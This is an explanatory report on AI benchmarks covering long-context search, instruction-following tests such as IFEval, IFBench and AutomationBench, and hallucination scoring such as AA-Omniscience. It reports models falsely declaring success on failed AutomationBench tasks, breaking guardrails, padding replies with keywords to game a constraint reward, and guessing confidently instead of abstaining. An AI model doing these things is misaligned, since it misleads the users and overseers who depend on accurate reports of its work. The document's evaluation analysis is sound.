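Scores rose first on shorter inputs, then on longer ones. AI Stats lists 77.3% for o3 in April 2025 and 94% for GPT-5.2 that December, both on inputs below 128,000 tokens. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens, close to the best models' scores with half as many tokens six months earlier.

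Scores from different sources are hard to compare. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* page lists a score of 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's table lists 38.7%. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover inputs of different lengths, so a comparison that doesn't state the lengths is of little use.

In September, OpenAI's launch report for GPT-6 Astra gave results for only one long-context test, MRCR, and the long-context section of Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1 contained only ProgramBench. Neither report relied on GraphWalks. The developers therefore provided no long-input result that covered both models, the two newest at the time.

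### Searching the input instead of reading it

A buyer might not need a model that can handle a million tokens at once, because a model with access to files can search them and open only the relevant pages. A GraphWalks problem would be almost trivial if the model could save the graph's links to a file and run a short program on them.

Belcak and colleagues tested this idea with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one condition, the model received the whole input. In the other, the documents were in a folder, and the model used ordinary search commands and read short extracts, usually up to 6,000 characters each. When the conversation became too long, the model summarized its progress and continued from the summary, which is called compaction.

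| Test | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| RULER | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| AA-LCR | 65% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |

Searching did at least as well as reading everything, with one small exception. LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code.

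The largest gains from searching are the least informative. Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, so it could not have read the RULER inputs of 256,000 or 500,000 tokens in full, or the longest inputs in the needle and BABILong tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's window was large enough, but its 80% on a single needle is hard to reconcile with the 91.5% that OpenAI reports for the harder eight-request test. The experiment's set-up may have lowered the scores for full inputs. The AA-LCR comparison is fairer because the documents mostly fit in both models' windows. Searching raised Opus 4.5's score on it by 19 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by one.

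Shorter contexts are also cheaper to run. On three open models, Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Customers don't always see that saving. At list prices, searching reduced the cost of running Opus 4.5 on AA-LCR from $52.00 to $26.50, but raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol on LongBench v2 from $79.20 to $90.20 because Sol took more steps.

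Performance on some tasks fell when the model had to work from short contexts. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, frequent summaries lowered both models' accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Smaller models had more trouble. Qwen 3 Coder Next's success rate at fixing software bugs fell from 53.0% to 3.6% under the tightest limit, mostly because it wrote out its working at such length that it had little room to make progress between summaries.

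A summary can omit something that matters later. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping the full record in a file that the model can search. OpenAI has introduced a similar feature for Astra in its coding tool, Codex, where the model keeps notes and its earlier contexts remain searchable.

Search works only if the model identifies a need to look. In the insurance task from GDP.pdf, the models were given the complete policy but didn't check the exclusions. A search for "collision" or "medical payments" might also miss the decisive definition, because it concerns vehicles used as a residence. Someone who knows insurance would look for exclusions without being prompted.

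The objection therefore weakens the case for choosing a model by the size of its context window or its score on pasted text, but a model that can search still has to decide what to read and combine what it finds. Adding search can also change which model scores higher. On AA-LCR, GPT-5.6 Sol led Opus 4.5 by 17 points when both received the full documents, but trailed it by one point when both could search. A law firm whose software gives the model a search tool should compare models with that tool switched on.

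## Instruction following

Instruction following means producing output that meets the explicit requirements in a request, which researchers usually call constraints. A model can do the task well and still break a constraint. For example, when asked to find a clause in a contract and quote it word for word, it might find the right clause but paraphrase it. It can also meet every constraint but do the task badly, such as by quoting the wrong clause.

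Helpfulness is broader than instruction following, because a helpful answer also has to be correct and useful to the person who asked. Inferring an unstated intention is a separate skill. If someone mentions a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, the model should leave out nuts even if the request doesn't mention them. Models also have to decide whose instructions take priority, for instance when a customer emails to demand something that company policy forbids.

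Following a request literally can defeat its evident purpose. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A recipe that can use "the", "add" and "sugar" only once each is hard to cook from. A test that scores only instruction following would still pass a garbled recipe without repetition over a good one that repeats words. A helpful model might write the good recipe and explain which requirement it dropped. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models prioritized the task in such cases, while models they had trained on constraints tended to prioritize the constraint.

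### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of constraint that a short program can check. They include word limits, required or forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, valid JSON (a data format that software can read) and a ban on commas. IFEval uses constraints like these because people disagree about whether a reply meets subjective ones, such as having "a funny tone".

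One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program counts the words but doesn't check the name, so "I don't know" would also pass.

Other prompts have two or three constraints. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description of at most 100 words with exactly three bullet points and no commas. A 90-word reply with three bullet points and one comma would pass two of the program's three checks.

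IFEval reports scores in two ways. The per-instruction score is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the per-prompt score is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. If a model meets two of the three constraints in one prompt and the only constraint in another, it scores 75% per instruction (three of four) and 50% per prompt (one of two).

Scoring can also be strict or loose. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds that sentence, the formatting symbols make a strict text match fail. Loose scoring repeats the check after removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the reply if any version passes. This allows an opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass a reply that exceeds the word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% per prompt with strict scoring and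 79.3% with loose scoring.

### Several constraints at once

Small error rates compound when a request has several constraints, as they do in long-context retrieval. If a model meets each of n constraints independently with probability p, it meets them all with probability pⁿ. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would satisfy all ten constraints in a request only about 60% of the time. To satisfy all ten 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

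Real constraints are not fully independent. A model that misunderstands a request may break several at once, which makes complete success more common than the formula predicts. Constraints that compete, such as a low word limit and a long list of required topics, have the opposite effect.

But the formula fits IFEval well. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of the prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual constraints under strict scoring. From that, the formula predicts a per-prompt score of 76.4%, half a point below the actual score. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model that met 55.8% of the constraints, it predicts about 43.5%, and the actual score was 43.1%.

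Pyatkin and colleagues tested five open models on harder prompts with up to five constraints each. The models met every constraint on 6% to 26% of the prompts. Of the replies that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five. If the prompts were spread evenly from one constraint to five, a 44% chance of meeting each constraint would produce almost the same pattern.

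Newer tests put many more constraints in each prompt. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces its own test, lists MOSAIC, with up to 20 constraints per prompt, and Complex Constraints, with up to 40. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each constraint would meet all 40 about 13% of the time.

### IFBench and models tuned to IFEval

By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Developers had been training for it. The Nemotron-4 340B technical report, for example, describes making training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

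Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether these models could follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question or putting every nth word in French. The team added them to 300 unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

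That gap partly reflects the team's choice of difficult constraints, so its training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types to a model's training raised its IFEval score but had little effect on its IFBench score. Models also did worse on IFEval when training used the same constraints with a different range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of the test's 1 to 20.

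The ability to follow constraints transferred to some extent to new kinds. The team trained a version of Tülu on IFEval's constraints and 29 new kinds that don't appear in IFBench, rewarding the model whenever a program confirmed that it had met a constraint. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%.

The training also had a drawback. In one problem, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in an answer of at least 972 words that contained certain keywords and highlighted at least six passages. A model with this training filled its reply with the keywords, repeated in bold. More generally, when GPT-4.1 graded replies against the requests without their constraints, it gave higher marks to the model from before the training.

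When the team also rewarded replies that a second model rated highly, Tülu regained most of what it had lost on a test of general chat quality, but its IFBench score fell back to 30%.

IFBench scores have since risen steeply. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The firm uses loose scoring, and its test has 294 questions, so Grok 4.3 leads by about one question.

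### Whether such constraints are too artificial

Pyatkin and colleagues used only constraints that a program could check, and they concede that the constraints can seem contrived as a result. Critics can object, for example, that nobody needs a reply in which the length of every word is a prime number.

Other items in IFBench are ordinary office requirements, such as a table with exactly seven rows, dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD or a fixed template. If a company's software reads a model's output, one misplaced field can stop the process. The strange constraints are also useful because developers are less likely to have trained models on them.

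The objection is stronger when people use an IFBench score to measure instruction following in general, because a model that is good at counting letters might still mention a merger that its user asked it to leave out.

Some instruction-following tests grade replies with rubrics. InFoBench breaks 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions, some about content, and an LLM judge answers each one. ComplexBench has 1,150 requests written by people, with about four constraints each, and uses both programs and GPT-4 to grade the replies. *LIFT* adds constraints that apply to only part of a reply, such as a rule that the introduction, but not the appendix, must avoid technical terms.

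Professional work can involve far longer lists of requirements. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Harvey, a typical task has 55 criteria, and a judge passes the work only if it meets all of them. This test is more realistic than IFEval, but its scores depend on the judges, whereas IFEval's program always gives the same result for the same reply.

### Instructions in a long conversation

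Users often set a rule at the start of a conversation and expect it to hold to the end. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user organising a children's film festival tells the model never to suggest films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. The user later asks for historical films about different cultures, and the model has to remember the rule.

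Only 69 of the conversations test this kind of memory for instructions. Another 113 test whether the model recalls relevant information the user mentioned earlier, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy when the user asks for desserts to make for her. In 41, the user revises a document several times and refers back to an earlier version. The other 50 test whether the model contradicts itself to agree with the user. The total score therefore partly measures inference and consistency.

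An LLM judge grades only the final reply, using a yes-or-no question that a person wrote for that conversation, such as whether any of the desserts contain nuts. The judge agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time. When it had to work from the whole conversation without such a question, it agreed with them 36% of the time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the original results with 41.4%. Scale Labs later reported 65.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking. Scale Labs had improved the judge and revised some tasks by then, which may account for part of the rise. With about 273 conversations, a lead must be roughly eight points to be significant without a paired comparison, so the order of these three models is uncertain.

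Scale Labs reports that models still had difficulty returning to earlier versions of a document, with a best score of 57.5%. On a spoken version of the test, it lists two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 60.4% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.4%, with margins of error of about 4.5 points.

These scores understate how often models succeed in ordinary conversations, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models failed it.

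### Rules inside agentic work

Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its main index in June 2026 but still runs the test on new models. It described the June version of the index as a shift towards agentic tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it added AutomationBench-AA, its version of a test by Zapier, a company that connects business applications. In this test, the instructions include rules that a model must find and obey while it does a job.

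*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) gives the example of a Zoom meeting with outside partners that clashes with a strategy session in Google Calendar. The model has to consult a spreadsheet of priority rules, add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the lower-priority meeting, and post a summary with both meetings' ID numbers in a particular Slack channel. The strategy session takes priority because the chief technology officer is attending. One of the partners asks for the opposite by email, but under the spreadsheet's rules the model should ignore such requests from outside.

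A program then makes 11 checks on the final state of the applications. Five are objectives, which the model has to make true. The other six are guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. For example, the strategy session must keep its title, and nothing may appear in the general Slack channel.

Zapier gives no partial credit. Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the model breaks any guardrail, and otherwise the share of objectives it completed. The two rules would score this task as follows:

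| What the model does | Objectives met | Guardrails broken | Artificial Analysis' score | Zapier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything correctly | 5 of 5 | 0 | 100% | pass |
| Leaves one ID number out of the summary | 4 of 5 | 0 | 80% | fail |
| Does everything, but also posts in the general channel | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0% | fail |
| Changes nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0% | fail |

The guardrails stop a model from gaining credit by, say, emailing the whole company to be sure of reaching the right person. A single violation scores zero, partly because some mistakes are hard to undo. But a stray Slack message gets the same zero as a changed client record, so a buyer who cares much more about one kind of violation needs to look at the individual failures.

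The choice of rule greatly affects the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% under Zapier's rule and about 38% under the Artificial Analysis rule, although the tasks may have changed slightly between the two runs.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (July 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%. The model completed 73% of the objectives but lost about a third of that credit for breaking guardrails. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 had almost the same score (42.6% and 42.1%), but GPT-5.5 broke more guardrails per task (0.66, compared with 0.46 for Gemini).

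Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 79.3% and completes 94% of the objectives, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page. The page also lists several weak models, including Gemma 3 27B, with no violations. They probably change so little that they have few chances to break anything, so a count of violations can't serve as the score.

AutomationBench tests instruction following along with other abilities. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 1.5% of Zapier's full tasks but 97% of a simpler set with explicit instructions and no misleading records. When Shepard and Salimans added hints about which functions to use, even small models completed around 80% to 100% of the tasks. Many failures therefore come from not finding the right information or function, though the models also ignored or paraphrased exact wording that a task required. Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72% of its failures,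 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91% of its own.

### Models with similar GPQA scores

Models with similar GPQA Diamond scores can score very differently on AutomationBench-AA. Claude Fable 5 was slightly behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on GPQA Diamond, but it led by about ten points on AutomationBench-AA in July. With 657 tasks, that lead is more than three standard errors. Fable 5's safety filter sent about 18% of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so the result reflects the service a customer would have received rather than Fable 5 alone.

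Part of that lead could come from better use of tools. The training experiment with Tülu isolates instruction following more cleanly. Tülu's IFBench score rose by 19 points while its MMLU score fell from 68.7% to 66.4%, so a developer can greatly improve a small model's instruction following without improving its academic knowledge. It is less clear whether frontier models with equal GPQA scores differ as much on simple constraints.

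### Whether reasoning helps

Letting a model reason before it acts seems to help it meet requirements. GPT-5.4 completed 7.6% of Zapier's tasks at high reasoning effort and 1.2% with reasoning turned off. Because this compares two settings of one model, it doesn't show the effect of training a model to reason.

Pyatkin and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of the training. They took raw versions of some models, which had learned only to predict text, and trained them to follow constraints, having them reason before answering. Qwen2.5 7B reached 53.7% on IFBench this way, compared with 45.9% when the training started from its chat version. Starting from the raw version led to a slightly lower score on IFEval. The raw version could also write five times as many tokens, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

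Training a model to reason could also make it worse at following instructions, because a reward for the correct answer alone doesn't depend on whether the model keeps to a word limit. MathIF tests for this by adding IFEval-style constraints to 420 math problems and grading both the answer and whether the response meets the constraints. ReasonIF applies rules about language, length or punctuation to the reasoning itself. A model could pass IFEval and fail ReasonIF, which would matter to a company whose staff need to be able to read the reasoning.

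Constraints can also interfere with reasoning. Pyatkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned worse when they had to follow a format. A user can separate reasoning from formatting by asking for the answer first and the format afterwards, as the multi-turn version of IFBench does. The trained chat version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.7% on that version, compared with 45.9% on single requests. But splitting the request doesn't always help. A model trained from the base version did slightly worse with two steps than with one.

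## Hallucination and knowing when not to answer

A user can tell a model to respond "I don't know" when it can't answer a question correctly. This takes more than instruction following, because the model also has to estimate whether its answer would be correct. If the estimate is wrong, the model may present a guess as a fact. People call this a hallucination, but they use the word for several faults, and a test for one can miss the others.

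### Four kinds of hallucination

Wrong recall means misstating a fact from memory, such as the year of a treaty. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, tests for it with 4,326 short questions, each with one undisputed answer. An LLM judge marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

TruthfulQA, from 2021, concentrates on popular misconceptions. One of its 817 questions asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned more of the misconceptions. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so TruthfulQA also scores how informative the answers are. It is now mainly of historical interest, since its questions and answers have been public for five years.

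A model that recalls facts well can still contradict a document its user supplied. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and tells it to answer only from that document. LLM judges check whether the reply addresses the request and whether the document supports its claims. The first check prevents a model from passing by saying almost nothing. Google later added this test to a larger FACTS suite that also covers recall, web search and images.

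Artificial Analysis runs two tests of professional work that penalise hallucination. MLCR-AA has 60 questions about long medical records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. In the legal test that the firm runs with Harvey, work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

Models also invent sources. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. To catch this, someone has to look up each cited work and read it to see whether it supports the claim. SimpleQA, FACTS Grounding and AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge) don't report how often models invent sources. Some AA-Omniscience questions ask for the name of a court case, but the test counts both invented cases and real but irrelevant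 ones as wrong, without distinguishing between them.

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. A model that is 70% sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right isn't overconfident, even though three are wrong. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam requires a confidence score with every answer, so testers can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. AA-Omniscience instead records whether the model answers or abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that it doesn't know.

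### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

MMLU and GPQA do not deduct points for wrong answers, so a blind guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 150 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. One abstains on the other 48 and scores 75.8%. The other guesses, gets about 12 more right and scores 81.8%. The usual correction for guessing would make the comparison even less fair, because it assumes that both models guessed. It would lower the score of the model that guessed to about 76% and the score of the model that abstained to 68%.

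Open questions reduce the incentive to guess but don't remove it. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, compared with no chance if they don't answer.

A deduction for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention earns zero, then an answer with probability p of being right is worth on average

p − k(1 − p)

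which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a deduction of one point, it pays to answer only when more than 50% sure. With a deduction of a third of a point, a blind guess among four options earns exactly nothing on average. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point on five-option questions for the same reason.

### Whether grading sustains hallucination

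Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy scoring is a main reason hallucination persists. Some facts in a new model's training text, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that would let the model work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the text, the team expects the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

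When developers then train the model further, they could teach it to say when it doesn't know. But they compete on benchmarks where a model that always answers beats an otherwise identical one that sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two models alongside the paper. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

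Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would solve the problem, because the many accuracy tests would outweigh them. They would rather add the penalty for wrong answers to the instructions of the main benchmarks. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% sure, because a mistake loses three points. By the formula above, a three-point deduction makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 75%.

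The argument is stronger about scores than about training. Developers can train a model with a different rule from the one a benchmark uses to grade it. In the SimpleQA example, OpenAI itself accepted slightly lower accuracy in return for far fewer errors, so developers can resist the pressure to guess. A new scoring rule would help only where the model has some internal signal of uncertainty, because a model that has high confidence in a misconception will answer anyway.

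The incentive to guess doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. When a model misreports a clause in a contract it was given, the right answer was in the text, so abstaining would also have been wrong.

Guesses can also be useful. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the firm's test, criticizes accuracy scoring for encouraging models to attempt every question, but accepts that attempts that might fail are worthwhile in tasks such as coding new features. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A GPQA score without deductions for wrong answers is a reasonable measure of how often a model's best guess is right, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have warned the user about the wrong ones.

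### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that deducts points for wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The team chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

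An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law was ambiguous, so the agent added the court and the year (the Privy Council, 2020). It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because it tested a detail of the source rather than knowledge of the subject. The team also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough.

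The tested model has no tools or documents. The prompt tells it to give only the answer, and to be clear if it doesn't know or needs more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Unlike the instructions that Kalai and colleagues recommend, the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering improves the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure, but a model could reasonably interpret the prompt as requiring much more certainty. A low score may therefore partly reflect how a model interprets the prompt.

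A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. The same applies if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, even if one of them is the right name.

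Some answers count as incorrect even though most people wouldn't call them hallucinations. For example, under the grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the right answer is version 1.5.0 of NumPy, a programming library.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Accuracy is c divided by the total. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

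index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This is the number of wrong answers the model gave divided by the total number of its wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

### The launch results

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of the total. Its index was therefore about 39 − 49 = −10. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, so it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly and its index was close to zero.

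The same arithmetic gives the last three columns of this table, except for Claude 4.1 Opus' published index:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Partial answers and abstentions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
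| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus came first, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but scored higher because it abstained so often.

These figures come from hard questions that the models answered without help. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying the results to easier or harder questions. An assistant answering everyday questions would be wrong much less often.

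A model could also rise in the ranking by answering more questions correctly, even if it were no more likely to decline the ones it couldn't answer. Gemini 3 Pro, released days later, scored 13 points, well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's.

### Results in autumn 2026

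Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some of the rest, and added new ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, and the firm now calls the index the Net Score. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

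The hallucination rates of four leading models differ enormously:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Overall Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | at least 68% | at most 19% | about 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59% | about 5% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | under 50% | under 4% | 50 (October) |

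All four rates come from Artificial Analysis. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other two are on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which also lists Net Scores of 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5.

The accuracy figures are estimates. With accuracy A and hallucination rate h, both as fractions, the Net Score divided by 100 is A − h(1 − A). Carbon's accuracy is therefore (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. Argon was not among the top three on Net Score, and third-placed Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, so Argon scored at most 46 and its accuracy is below 50%. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Artificial Analysis still included Fable 5.1 in that ranking, Astra's accuracy was at least Fable 5.1's 68%.

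Carbon and Opus 5.5 are the most informative pair, because they were one point apart on the overall index but 39 points apart on the hallucination rate, even though the index gives that rate a small weight. Each rate is calculated from roughly a thousand or more questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so its standard error is at most about 1.6 points. Chance can't explain the 39-point gap, or even the nine-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

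Among these four models, the more accurate ones also had higher hallucination rates. Guessing more often probably explains part of this, because it raises both numbers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets two wrong and abstains on 48. Its hallucination rate is 4% and its Net Score is 48. If it also answered those 48 and got a quarter right, its accuracy would rise to 62% and its hallucination rate to 100%, but its Net Score would fall to 24. Argon may be able to answer more questions correctly than its accuracy suggests.

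### Overall ability and reliability

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on most others, and accuracy on AA-Omniscience seems to follow that pattern. Larger models tend to be more accurate, and in November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second in both accuracy and the overall index. The hallucination rate is much less closely related to other benchmark scores.

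Jackson and colleagues compared their launch results for AA-Omniscience with the Intelligence Index of the time, which still included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but poorly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with weaker general results, did better on AA-Omniscience than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, also beat larger ones. These cases show that overall ability is an unreliable guide to performance on AA-Omniscience, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient to measure how weak the relationship is.

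On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, the most accurate model has repeatedly not been the one with the lowest hallucination rate. When the benchmark launched, Grok 4 was the most accurate and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. In later results, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate (57%) and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%). On version 1.1, before Fable 5.2 came out, Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

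The rate can also change greatly between one model and its successor. On version 1, it fell by 41 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points. Astra scored just 1.4 points higher on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's results, so someone who compared the models by that score would have missed how much less often Astra guessed.

Such changes partly test Kalai and colleagues' argument. If developers respond to what benchmarks reward, models should hallucinate less once a widely quoted index counts hallucinations. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main index in the same revision that dropped MMLU-Pro.

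Google's models then improved sharply. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's high overall score partly to fewer hallucinations. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, with its 92% rate, months after the revision. Developers can clearly lower the rate when they try, but it is uncertain how much the index influences whether they try.

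Reliability also varies by subject. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A hospital and a law firm could therefore reasonably choose different models. They would need the full results, though, because Jackson and colleagues consider the public sample too small for comparisons within a subject.

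### What the hallucination rate can hide

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Readers easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong, which is how *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it. That article gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

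A model with a much higher hallucination rate may make about as many errors as another. The following two models are hypothetical, and neither gives partial answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 30% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 16% | 14% |
| Wrong answers, share of answers given | 19% | 32% |

When model B gives an answer, that answer is wrong 32% of the time, compared with 19% for model A. Someone who sees only the answers and can't check them therefore has more reason to trust model A, even though model B has a lower hallucination rate and makes slightly fewer errors overall.

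Similarly, at launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, excluding partial answers. That compares with about 56% for GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered rarely, and the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of zero, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 at launch. None of the tested models came close to always abstaining, and the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. But a model that knows very little can have a low rate. In a later set of version 1 results, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A buyer therefore needs to see accuracy alongside hallucination rates. The index combines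 the two, and a model that always abstained would no longer rank near the top because the best models now score around 50.

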